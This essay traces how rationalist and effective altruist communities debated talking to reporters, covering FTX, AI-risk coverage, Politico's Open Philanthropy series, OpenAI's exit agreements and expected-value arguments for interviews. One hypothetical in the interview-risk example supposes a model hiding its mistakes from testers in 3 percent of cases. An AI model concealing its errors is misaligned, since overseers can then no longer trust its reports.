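Among the blunter commenters, one said that most people should answer "no comment", as they would with the police, unless they had a specific reason to take the risk. Another wanted sources to make their own video and audio recording of every interview. A recording protects well against invented quotations but much less well against selection, which Alexander thought was the more common danger. The recording can prove what the source said, but only to people who look for it after reading the article.

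One user was puzzled by the distrust because reporters had always treated him well and helped him sell his products. Someone replied that he wanted something else from reporters, since a person selling a product mainly needs attention, while a person explaining an argument also needs readers to understand its qualifications.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters and largest donors, so reporters began contacting people throughout the movement. JackM (2022) described one such message in *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. JackM planned to ignore the message and asked what others should do.

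The Centre for Effective Altruism told organisers of local groups that if a journalist wanted to talk, "we recommend you politely decline." It explained that the situation would keep changing for at least a few weeks and that interviews could be harder than usual. It could not yet offer media training, but it gave an address for organisers who were receiving requests. In *Media attention on EA (again)*, a staff member added that the Centre's usual advice about journalists still applied and that public comments about FTX could have legal consequences.

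Yudkowsky's answer in the same thread (listed under the name JKM in another copy) was much broader. "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters," he wrote, unless you know that a particular reporter has covered subjects you understand accurately and fairly. He almost always refused requests. If one seemed important, he offered to answer questions off the record to find out whether the reporter wanted knowledge or just a quotation. Only one reporter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had ever accepted.

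He took this as evidence that the others had no interest in knowledge. The evidence is weak, because he did not say how many he had asked, and reporters have other reasons to decline. A reporter with a deadline that evening might be curious but have no time for a conversation that could not go into the article. An offer to speak on background would have been a fairer test.

Aaronson, Yudkowsky and the forum's more cautious members followed different policies. Aaronson refused to talk to Metz because of a particular article. In his view, this gave other reporters a reason to behave better than Metz. Yudkowsky refused nearly all reporters by default, which gives them little reward for being careful. Forum members who set conditions could still get their views into print. Several commenters on *Media attention on EA (again)* recommended answering in writing, and one liked the idea of a public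 thread for a journalist's questions. Forbes quoted a written comment from Gideon Futerman, an effective altruist, who said the scandal had badly damaged confidence in the movement's leaders. Another commenter on the forum post thought the distrust of journalists was "overstated".

Despite the advice, some people talked to the press. In *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, written for New York magazine, van Zuylen-Wood (2022) recounted how Rocky Schwartz, who ran a New York group funded by the Centre, met a reporter in a bar and discussed what responsibility the movement might bear for Bankman-Fried.

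### What the newsroom sees

Much of the Centre's advice was ordinary corporate practice. Companies commonly tell employees to send reporters to the press office, especially when lawsuits are likely, and a LessWrong commenter had recommended the same. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself commented publicly in its *Statement on recent events* (2022), posted on 12 November, saying that any fraud at FTX would be contrary to the movement's principles. It had also put a member of staff in charge of communications for the whole movement.

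The comparison with a company's press policy is imperfect. A press office usually offers the reporter something in return, such as a spokesperson or a written answer, while a person who follows Yudkowsky's first rule may offer nothing. A company can reasonably try to coordinate its employees' public statements, but effective altruism is a movement whose members often disagree with its leaders, so a reporter who talks only to the central office will miss much of the story. A company can also send callers to its press office without teaching its staff that reporters are dishonest. LessWrong had plenty of arguments for silence, but *Why Talk to Journalists* did not appear among the posts it files under *Journalism* until November 2025.

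A reporter who gets no answer can't easily tell whether the person fears being misquoted or has something to hide. During a fraud scandal, the reporter will quickly think of the second explanation. The article still has to appear, so the reporter calls someone else, who may be a critic, a former member or someone less careful. The reporter may also mention the refusal in the article.

*Revisiting EA's media policy*, a post critical of the movement's caution, describes a case at a hotel that housed effective altruists. A friend strongly urged the residents not to engage with a journalist who wanted to visit, and they asked him to stay away. He came anyway, and they turned him away at the front door. The post says the last paragraph of his article read like a substitute for what he would have written if they had let him see what people were doing inside, and it assumes that they had annoyed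 him. The friend later pointed out that her advice had come mostly from her own experience, not from the Centre's policy. According to the post, the residents knew of no pressure from the Centre, only that it had published articles advising against engaging with journalists.

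## AI risk becomes major news, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed. Effective altruists had just been told to decline interviews about the fraud when reporters took up AI risk, which many effective altruists badly wanted to discuss publicly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By the end of the month Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's.

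Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In a Time essay called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called on governments to stop large training runs everywhere, indefinitely. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent those runs. He wrote that people hearing about the problem for the first time "deserve to hear, honestly, what it would take".

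Four months earlier, Yudkowsky had told effective altruists that the first rule was not to talk to reporters. The essay did not break that rule, since he wrote it himself and could include every qualification he wanted, but he could not choose which part of it people would discuss, even on a friendly forum. It made news when Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, raised the subject at a White House press briefing. Under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians ignore an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that such a prominent member wanted governments to commit themselves to "pre-emptive military strikes".

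### Hinton and Metz

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern chatbots, was leaving Google. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* credits the first report to Cade Metz. Hinton, who was 75, told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) repeated his remark that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

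Metz, whom many rationalists regarded as the reporter least worth helping, had now published the interview that made Hinton the most respected spokesman for their central worry. A Stanford student who organised an AI safety group told The Washington Post that after Hinton quit, he heard people discussing the subject in the halls of the computer science building.

Hinton also objected to the article. He wrote on Twitter that day that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", but said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Metz had written that Hinton quit to speak freely about the risks of AI, which is close to Hinton's own account, so Hinton was objecting to an implication elsewhere in the piece.

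Alexander had made the same kind of complaint about Metz in 2021, but Hinton was famous enough for other outlets to carry his correction in their own stories. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) carried it within hours. Hinton kept giving interviews, and later in May he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, after which reporters could write whole articles about AI risk without mentioning LessWrong.

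### Every interview, or only careful ones

On 31 March 2023, with the pause letter still in the news, a post called *Keep Making AI Safety News* appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It argued that attention would bring money and researchers into the field, make companies more careful and push politicians towards regulation. Because most news stories fade within days, the post called for people who could speak for AI safety to appear on any outlet that would have them. Its model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-city mayor who became a household name, and later US transportation secretary, by appearing almost anywhere. The post said that choosing words carefully and avoiding hostile reporters mattered "much less" than keeping the coverage going.

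This was close to the opposite of the fidelity model, under which effective altruists were supposed to avoid media that strip out qualifications. The author thought that beginners would remember only that AI might kill everyone, even if the qualifications were included, that this was the most important part, and that anyone who wanted the details could find them later. In a follow-up, the author guessed that fewer than a quarter of articles would be hostile, and that one bad interview would do little harm if the next three were serious.

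A LessWrong commenter answered, "I strongly prefer to speak the truth than to get coverage". When someone objected that the post had not told anybody to lie, the commenter made the better argument that an interview pushes the guest into a role. A host may want an enemy of the AI companies, or a more extreme version of the guest's opinion, and it takes effort to resist while still making a point. A guest who has decided not to worry about wording will probably say things they do not believe. The commenter thought readers respected Yudkowsky's essay in Time because he sounded just as he always did. The post had also left out the danger that AI risk would become a partisan issue, as global warming had.

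The main objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was that people who hear that AI is powerful and dangerous might remember only that it is powerful, and decide to build it first. A commenter pointed out that people worried about safety had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so earlier warnings had arguably helped to start the race. The author replied that this time was different because anyone could now see what GPT-4 could do.

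The author had the stronger argument in that exchange, because by 2023 companies and governments had little need for an activist to tell them that AI was valuable. The objection about roles was harder to answer, and the best response is another commenter's suggestion to accept the interviews but prepare for them. The author had no data to support the guess about hostility. Several hostile or sceptical investigations did follow, but their reporters were less interested in whether the technical argument was right than in who was funding it and how the people who believed it behaved.

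### Money on campus

In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), the Washington Post examined student AI safety groups, which had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into the field. Its new fellowship could pay a student leader up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. At Stanford, two professors had received more than $1.5 million for research on existential risk.

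The Post also quoted a blog post by Gabriel Mukobi, who had started Stanford's group. He planned to "funnel" the most promising students towards AI safety work and, to protect the group's reputation, avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Paul Edwards, a sceptical Stanford fellow, said the movement's online forums worked like peer review without academia.

The grants and salaries are facts, and Mukobi described his plan in his own words. The suggestion that money created the students' fear is an inference, and the article contains evidence against it. Mukobi found the idea of extinction hard to believe at first, but changed his mind as he watched AI improve. Stipends help explain why students have time to run a club, but they are a weaker explanation for Hinton's departure from Google. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, argued more plausibly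 that the movement drew attention away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that those harms deserved a robust response and, like the more speculative dangers, came from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had chosen to focus on the speculative dangers partly because others neglected them. His reply shows that the foundation was not indifferent to present harms, but it leaves open whether the foundation's money drew students away from studying them.

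Mukobi gave the Post an interview, and its portrayal of him was fairly favorable. The reporter called him patient and more measured than his emails, and reported that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. Edwards, who still thought climate change was the larger threat, ended by saying there should be room to think about AI safety.

### Money in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, part of a series on AI safety money by Brendan Bordelon, who reported on technology lobbying. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had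 a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A LessWrong member listed the series in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

Open Philanthropy also had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of the foundation's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, had received more than $15 million from the foundation that spring. In April a RAND researcher circulated a plan to license advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said he made the request because the plan was not final, and that its funders could not influence its conclusions.

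The critics in the article inferred from these facts that the network served the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine answered that the proposed rules would burden the richest companies in particular, because smaller ones were not building such dangerous systems. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of the foundation's work, promised that any profit from his investment in Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. The companies' positions only partly supported the critics' inference, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed them as "picking winners".

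Politico's most useful discovery was a document from August 2022 which said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. The document also described ideological diversity as valuable and required no particular worldview, so it does not prove that fellows were screened for their beliefs, but it is a better reason to doubt the denials than a critic's opinion.

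"Took over Washington" was a strong claim to make about a dozen or so fellows. One senator's office said that its Horizon fellow did little work on AI, and others said that the senators made their own decisions. Politico had taken many of the fellows' names and jobs from Horizon's own website, but a former congressman told Politico that the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from, and a professor called it "kind of hidden". Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation in Fortune's AI newsletter, presented their suspicion as something the investigation had "revealed", and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". This is the kind of distortion described by the fidelity model, which Kerry Vaughan had proposed.

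Effective altruists complained in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* that Politico's article made them sound like a conspiracy with "shadowy tendrils". One commenter thought funders' attempts to influence AI companies from the inside still deserved discussion, and cited an activist's view that this approach made funders reluctant to pay for public campaigns for a pause. The commenter shared Politico's concern about the funders' closeness to the companies, but for the opposite reason, since the critics in Politico's article thought the funders had exaggerated the danger.

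Politico later covered the other side too. Its article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign against new AI rules led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and the investors Andreessen Horowitz. This makes it unlikely that Politico simply held a grudge against people worried about AI, though the later article did not undo the first story's effect. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* still described Horizon by its links to effective altruism.

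### Accounts of mistreatment

The most serious allegations had appeared in a March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Ellen Huet. Women from the Bay Area's rationalist and effective altruist circles alleged sexual harassment and abuse, and other people described mental breakdowns among members preoccupied with the danger from AI. Such accounts can show that a community has a serious problem, but not how common the problem is or whether it is worse than in other groups whose members live, work and date together.

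Bloomberg's headline, "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession", also implied that the obsession caused the harms in the article, an inference that is difficult to test. Fear of extinction may well wear people down or make a leader's demands seem urgent, but harassment is also common among people with no opinion about AI.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published later in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, took up a related question. It found that people in vulnerable positions were more likely to be mistreated and less able to leave, but that vulnerability alone did not explain why some rationalists ended up in abusive groups. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knew many members of dysfunctional groups inside and outside the community, said that one person could have a very good experience in an organisation where another had a very bad one. A major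 difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

If she is right, contented members could read Bloomberg's article and sincerely not recognise their community, just as LessWrong readers in Toronto and London had not recognised the party the New York Observer described in 2012. Their good experiences would not refute the women's accounts. The habit of treating reporters as enemies is especially risky here, because someone whom the community's leaders have failed may have nobody but a reporter to tell.

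### The Guardian at Lighthaven

In June 2024 The Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". It combined two stories about Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus. FTX's bankruptcy estate was suing to recover about $5 million. Lighthaven had also just hosted Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The festival's guests included several people known for their views on race and genetics.

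Quillette (2024), a magazine that often defends controversial speakers, listed factual errors in the Guardian's article. The reporters had called Manifund a prediction market run by the company Manifold, but it was an independent grant programme, as its homepage made clear. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, denied that FTX money had paid for Lighthaven. The Guardian corrected parts of the article.

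The reporters had a court document to support their claims about the money. In it, the estate alleged that FTX's foundation had wired $1 million to a title company as a deposit on the property, and that some of the foundation's other grants had probably gone towards the purchase. Habryka said that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants for other projects and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX failed. He said the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone and the title company still held it. Newspapers can fairly report a plaintiff's allegations if readers can tell that they are one side's case and can easily find the denial. One critic counted ten paragraphs before Habryka's denial appeared, even in the corrected version.

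Habryka admitted that he had left some of the FTX estate's messages unanswered in 2023 because the lawyers he consulted told him to wait. His silence made Lightcone's position worse, and the estate cited it in its complaint. He later thought the advice had been "kind of a mistake". In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations from the end of November 2024, Lightcone reported that it had settled, returning around half of what FTX had given it and spending another 15 percent of that sum on lawyers. It maintained that FTX had never given money directly for Lighthaven, though FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively.

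The part about the speakers held up better. Austin Chen of Manifold, who had invited most of them, replied in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). He listed all 57 featured speakers so that readers could judge the event as a whole, and was scornful of "two journalists who didn't even bother to come". He wrote that he did not endorse everything his guests believed, but that each had something interesting to add and that a betting market needs people who disagree. Months earlier, the organisers had discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen had tried to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and conceded that he could have done more.

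*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), a pseudonymous account by an attendee, called the Guardian article flawed but accepted its core claim. It counted eight special guests, at Manifest and a related event, LessOnline, whom the author associated with eugenics or racial theories of intelligence. The author enjoyed most of the conversations but described people testing how receptive strangers were to racially inflammatory ideas. The account is one person's impression, and it gave few details that could be checked because the author feared the community's reaction.

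A member of the Lighthaven team replied that the article was inaccurate in almost every paragraph and "deliberately designed to cause damage". The article did contain factual errors, but the team member also objected to its use of Scott Alexander's surname, a weaker complaint because Alexander had been signing it publicly since January 2021. A journalist in the same thread said they would be "deeply embarrassed to publish a story with so many errors", but still thought it fair to call the event controversial.

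The headline's weakest point was the connection between its two halves. Bankman-Fried's foundation had funded Lightcone in 2022. Manifest's organisers rented the site in 2024, and Habryka said he would rent it to almost anyone who paid enough, including AI companies whose work he condemned. But LessOnline was Lightcone's own event, so that defence does not apply to its guests. The errors also gave Lightcone's defenders an easier subject than the guest list. One effective altruist complained that nearly everyone on Twitter was arguing about the mistakes and almost nobody about the speakers. A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank told Chen he stayed away from Manifest because of such guests.

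### Letting reporters in

Effective altruists had already argued about whether critical reporters should attend their events. In February 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism let a journalist who had criticized the movement and some of its members attend its Bay Area conference. *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists* expressed mixed feelings about the decision and did not name the journalist, who had done nothing wrong. It argued that admitting only friendly reporters would be "at best ethically problematic", and that it would be hypocritical to complain that critics misunderstood the movement and then object when one came to learn about it.

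People go to these conferences partly to see friends. The author imagined an attendee who is open about being bisexual at an after-party but would not want a national newspaper's fact-checker to confirm it. The Centre had made every journalist agree that the conference was off the record by default, but a reporter could still confirm a private remark with somebody else, as the author feared. The author proposed telling attendees in advance that a critic was coming. This seems right, and it would have been easy for the Centre to do.

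Andrew Marantz had much wider access for his March 2024 New Yorker article, "Among the A.I. Doomsayers". He spent time in Berkeley with Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, and went to gatherings where guests compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. He also reported on the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He described his subjects' jobs, friends and disagreements, so readers could follow the dispute through the people involved.

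Giving Marantz access did not let Grace and her friends control how the article was presented. The print headline, "O.K., Doomer", was a joke at their expense, and most of them would not call themselves doomsayers. A reader could reasonably complain that an article built around dinners and group houses makes a technical question look like the custom of an odd group. But the guests would have seemed just as odd in an article by someone who had never met them, and Marantz could at least ask them to explain what they meant.

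### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI and said very little about why. Kelsey Piper of Vox, the rationalist journalist who had argued with Metz about how to cover Slate Star Codex, found one reason they kept quiet. She reported, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

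An agreement like this hinders ordinary reporting because former employees who decline interviews cannot explain that a contract requires it, and the reporter may conclude that there is nothing to tell. Piper needed documents and a source who had not signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused the agreement and disclosed on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was most of his family's wealth. An important part of the story was therefore public on the community's own forum before Vox reported it.

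Altman answered within about a day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also said that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature made his ignorance harder to excuse, but it does not prove that he lied, because executives do sign papers they have not read closely.

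*Articles about recent OpenAI departures* records that Altman at first invited worried former employees to contact him individually. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI promised that former employees would keep their vested equity whatever happened, and that it would free all of them from any one-sided agreement that silenced them. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, notes that Bloomberg confirmed both promises. One commenter on the post disputed the word "all" because they had seen nobody confirm that every former employee received the message. If OpenAI had left out a few prominent safety researchers, those people would still be unable to say so.

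Piper's ties to the community probably helped her get OpenAI's documents, since a source risking millions of dollars will want to trust the reporter. But OpenAI gave way because she had the documents, and because readers could object to a lifelong ban on criticism without believing that AI might kill anyone. A reporter without ties to the community could have published the same documents to the same effect, if a source had been willing to share them.

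On 4 June Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They gave the story to Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, regardless of what their friends thought of the newspaper. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protection from retaliation if employees went public after other channels had failed. Hinton endorsed the letter.

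Six of the thirteen signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. Many newsrooms would not have printed an anonymous employee's opinion that the companies' safeguards were inadequate, but the joint letter let the six express it alongside named colleagues who could defend it publicly. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. That hotline was internal, and the signatories had asked for a way to reach people outside the company.

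## The case for talking to reporters and the funding of AI journalism, 2024 to 2026

The employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 took it to The New York Times. Other people who worried about AI faced the smaller decision of whether to talk when a reporter called. The usual advice in rationalist and effective altruist circles was still to be very careful or say nothing. Over the next two years, several members of the community publicly argued about this advice. Meanwhile, effective altruism's funders spent millions of dollars training and paying reporters.

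### Hostile witnesses

In 2024, Nathan Young argued for being suspicious of journalists in an open message of advice to them. He had spoken to journalists about ten times, and about five articles had quoted him. He wrote that he dealt with them "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers", and that they had hurt him or stressed him out more often than almost any other group.

Much of Young's complaint was about the rule that a conversation is on the record by default. He asks close friends before he tweets something they said, but a reporter who has just met him may publish his words to hundreds of thousands of people without asking. He therefore opened conversations by proposing to keep everything off the record and approve particular quotations afterwards, but even some journalists he respected refused.

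He also thought that reporters mistook a string of accurate sentences for an accurate article. He argued, for example, that an article about SpaceX rockets and bird habitats might quote an environmental agency correctly and still mislead, because it would never mention that the reporters' own cats had probably killed more birds than the rockets. Reporters avoid the word "probably", so they leave out the comparison that would help readers decide whether to care. The claim about the cats was Young's guess, though, and the comparison fails if the birds near the launch site were rare.

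Young had twice asked a journalist to take responsibility for the headline before giving a quotation, and one of the two agreed. Commenters objected that editors often write the headlines, and that The New York Times was unlikely to give up a fifth of its clicks to win interviews with LessWrong readers. Young answered that journalists have more influence over headlines than they admit, and that a source loses almost nothing by asking.

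Another commenter thought that Young's standards would stop journalists from publishing their most valuable stories. Kelsey Piper could not have published her conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed if he had been able to veto it. Someone replied that important revelations usually come from insiders who want to expose a problem, rather than from executives who misspeak. That was true of the story about OpenAI's exit agreements, but not of Bankman-Fried's messages. Young's rule suits a researcher explaining a paper, who has little to hide and much to lose from a careless paraphrase. But chief executives can propose the same rule, and a reporter who always accepts it will rarely be able to publish their damaging admissions.

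### The case for picking up the phone

A professional journalist who had covered AI for more than a year, and who posts as utilistrutil, argued for talking to reporters. Utilistrutil had reviewed LessWrong's older advice on the subject and found that it often amounted to "Don't." The site's *Journalism* page dates utilistrutil's two main posts to 24 November 2025. The first explains why people in AI safety should talk to journalists, and the second explains how.

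Utilistrutil's main argument is that people in AI safety need a way to reach companies, politicians or the public if their plans depend on those groups acting, and that news stories provide one. Reports about ChatGPT users who developed delusions, for example, reached OpenAI's investors, employees and customers, any of whom could put pressure on the company. When safety researchers stay silent, reporters quote company spokesmen and accelerationists instead. Utilistrutil thought people overestimated how often reporters misquote sources, partly because they had "over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident", letting one bad case shape their view of every reporter.

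utilistrutil wrote that a single quotation could connect an ordinary story about AI to the danger of catastrophe. The example was a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that the race between companies was "incredibly intense" and that they were all rushing to release products. The quotation turned a story about one family's tragedy into a story about an industry, but it did not mention extinction or loss of control, and a reader could easily take it as a complaint about careless product launches. It therefore supports the more modest claim that a source can widen a story beyond the event that prompted it.

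Utilistrutil made a separate argument to people who work at AI companies, some of whom justify their jobs by saying that they could blow the whistle if things went badly wrong. Whistleblowing is hard, and harder for someone who has never called a journalist, so utilistrutil recommended practising with something unimportant first. Journalists benefit when more people talk to them, but the advice is sound regardless. Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 letter had to learn how to deal with the press while risking their careers.

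### Is an interview worth the risk?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a reporter asks a researcher about a safety test, and the researcher wants to make one point, that the model hid its mistakes in 3 percent of cases. The researcher counts an accurate article as a gain of 10 and one that leaves readers thinking the model usually hides its mistakes as a loss of 20, because those readers would have been better off hearing nothing. With a 10 percent chance of error, the interview has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7, so the researcher should talk. Refusing would be the better choice only if the error did more than nine times as much harm as the accurate article did good.

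In the comments under utilistrutil's post, someone asked whether a person is being honest if they type only true statements into a program that posts the opposite of whatever they type. Another commenter answered that reporters select from what sources say but do not reverse it, because the rules forbid that. Utilistrutil then argued that a person who cares mainly about consequences might accept a program that reversed only one statement in ten, because the nine accurate statements could outweigh the reversed one.

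The objection to this was that the one in ten might be the most important. A dishonest reporter who wanted to look factual while pushing an agenda would misreport a statement whenever the benefit was large enough relative to the expected penalty for getting caught. The benefit is likely to be greatest for the statements that matter most to readers, so the errors will tend to fall there.

To include this in the example, suppose the researcher makes nine background statements as well as the main point. Each adds 1 if the article gets it right and subtracts 1 if it gets it wrong. The article gets exactly one of the ten statements wrong.

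| Statement that goes wrong | Calculation | Value of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| A background statement | 10 + 8 − 1 | +17 |
| Any of the ten, at random | 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × (−11) | +14.2 |
| The main point | 9 − 20 | −11 |

The reporter gets nine statements in ten right in every row, so a low error rate alone does not determine whether the researcher should talk. With these numbers, the researcher should refuse only if the error has more than about a 61 percent chance of affecting the main point. That assumes refusing has no downside. If the article will appear anyway, quoting only a company spokesman, and the researcher counts that as a loss of 5, the threshold rises to about 79 percent.

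Utilistrutil accepted that reporters might get important statements wrong more often, but doubted that they think like the reporter in the objection. Utilistrutil argued that reporters hate looking inaccurate, so they take most care with the claims that readers and rivals will check. Their errors tend to appear in passages that get little scrutiny, such as a hurried explanation of the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. Utilistrutil also thought that reporters mostly want a big story to advance their careers, and care less about promoting a political agenda.

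One of utilistrutil's earlier examples fits this account. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that AI companies were getting smaller improvements from their usual method of training larger models on more data. In a follow-up, it reported that Google's staff were responding by adjusting the settings that control training. Engineers on Twitter ridiculed this because every company adjusts those settings. Utilistrutil guessed that an engineer had actually told the reporter that the team was rechecking its settings for gains it had missed. If so, the article got a technical detail wrong but the main news right.

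Another example fits the objection better. In early 2025, Axios reported on planned job cuts that threatened the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. One reader was convinced that the institute was effectively finished, then heard from knowledgeable people that it had about an even chance of surviving. It still existed a month later. This misleading impression concerned the main point of the story, and the reader blamed it on the media's bias towards saying that something is happening. Utilistrutil replied that the reader was still better off knowing that the institute was in danger.

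The person who raised the objection later suggested that reporters seldom invent falsehoods but often go along with misleading claims that their colleagues already make. Utilistrutil agreed, and called the coverage of data centres' water use an example of this "at its worst". This concession is damaging because fear of embarrassment protects sources only from embarrassing mistakes. A reporter who repeats what every other outlet has said runs little risk of embarrassment, even when the mistake is the main point of the story.

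### Hundreds of interviews

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, had much more experience with reporters than Young. In an essay written after The New Yorker's March 2024 article on Berkeley's "doomsayers", she said she had talked to maybe hundreds of journalists and could recall perhaps two cases where the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly. Her policy was to talk to them as much as possible, in a relaxed way and without much of an agenda. The New Yorker had called her "an oversharer" and described her chaotic preparations for a dinner party at her house, a portrayal she found accurate and agreeable.

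If "hundreds" means 200, Grace had a bad experience about once in a hundred interviews. Young recalled, fairly vaguely, two badly mangled quotations from about five articles, a rate of 40 percent. They were not counting quite the same thing, and both relied on memory, but the gap is large enough to reverse the decision in the one-point example. The interview is worth +9.7 at Grace's rate but −2 at Young's, where the researcher should refuse. Both policies could be sensible if Young and Grace can each expect their own experience to continue.

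Grace offered several explanations for why others fare worse:

- **Expectations.** She may see an imperfect summary where someone else sees a lie. Some people thought The New Yorker should have written about a technical paper and left out the personal anecdotes, which to her missed the value of such an article.
- **Tolerance for risk.** A small chance of a hostile article does not trouble her much. If a reporter lied about her, she would say so publicly, and perhaps other reporters would then want to talk to her.
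- **Different reporters or topics.** Someone who calls about her surveys of AI researchers may already be in a cooperative mood. But she has also discussed her dating life and the end of the world with reporters, and that went well too.
- **Personality.** She may be likeable, or may seem too naive for anyone to take advantage of without feeling bad.
- **Attitude.** Reporters can probably tell when a source regards them as an enemy, and may start to wonder what the source is hiding.

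The last explanation would mean that the community's distrust had caused some of the coverage that seemed to justify it. Grace could not test it on herself because she had always had the same attitude. Scott Aaronson's experience suggests that it is not a complete explanation. He trusted Metz, spent many hours helping him and urged others to do the same, but the article still dismayed him. A reader of Grace's essay suggested instead that people are happy for journalists to describe their good sides accurately but not their bad sides, so her approach works for her because she has little to hide.

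That would explain the difference between Grace and Alexander well. Embarrassing details about a dinner party did Grace little harm, while the Times's first proposal threatened Alexander's medical practice before he had said anything about his blog. Grace did not recommend her policy to others, because she did not understand why it worked.

### What sources can ask for

Utilistrutil's practical guide tells sources to avoid the usual terms for permissions, since people define them differently. Before saying anything sensitive, sources should instead settle whether the reporter will name them, exactly how the article will describe them if not, and whether the reporter will quote or paraphrase them. The description is easy to forget, but a careless one can expose a source, since "someone who was in the room during the talks" might fit only four people, while "a researcher at the company" might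 fit 200.

These agreements depend on a reporter's reputation rather than the law. They also cover only what the reporter publishes, so a source who wants the conversation kept private has to ask for that separately. Utilistrutil thought "off the record" protected sources less than they imagine, because telling a reporter something makes publication more likely than keeping quiet, even if the reporter can only use it as a lead to confirm elsewhere.

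The guide also recommends preparing one to three main points, with simple analogies, and asking the reporter questions to check that they understood them. A source can ask what the angle is, who else the reporter has talked to and when the story will appear. In a high-stakes interview, the reporter may bluff. For example, anyone who answers "Why do you think the CEO fired them?" has confirmed that the firings happened. The guide says a plain refusal works better than an evasion, since reporters are used to evasions and will ask again.

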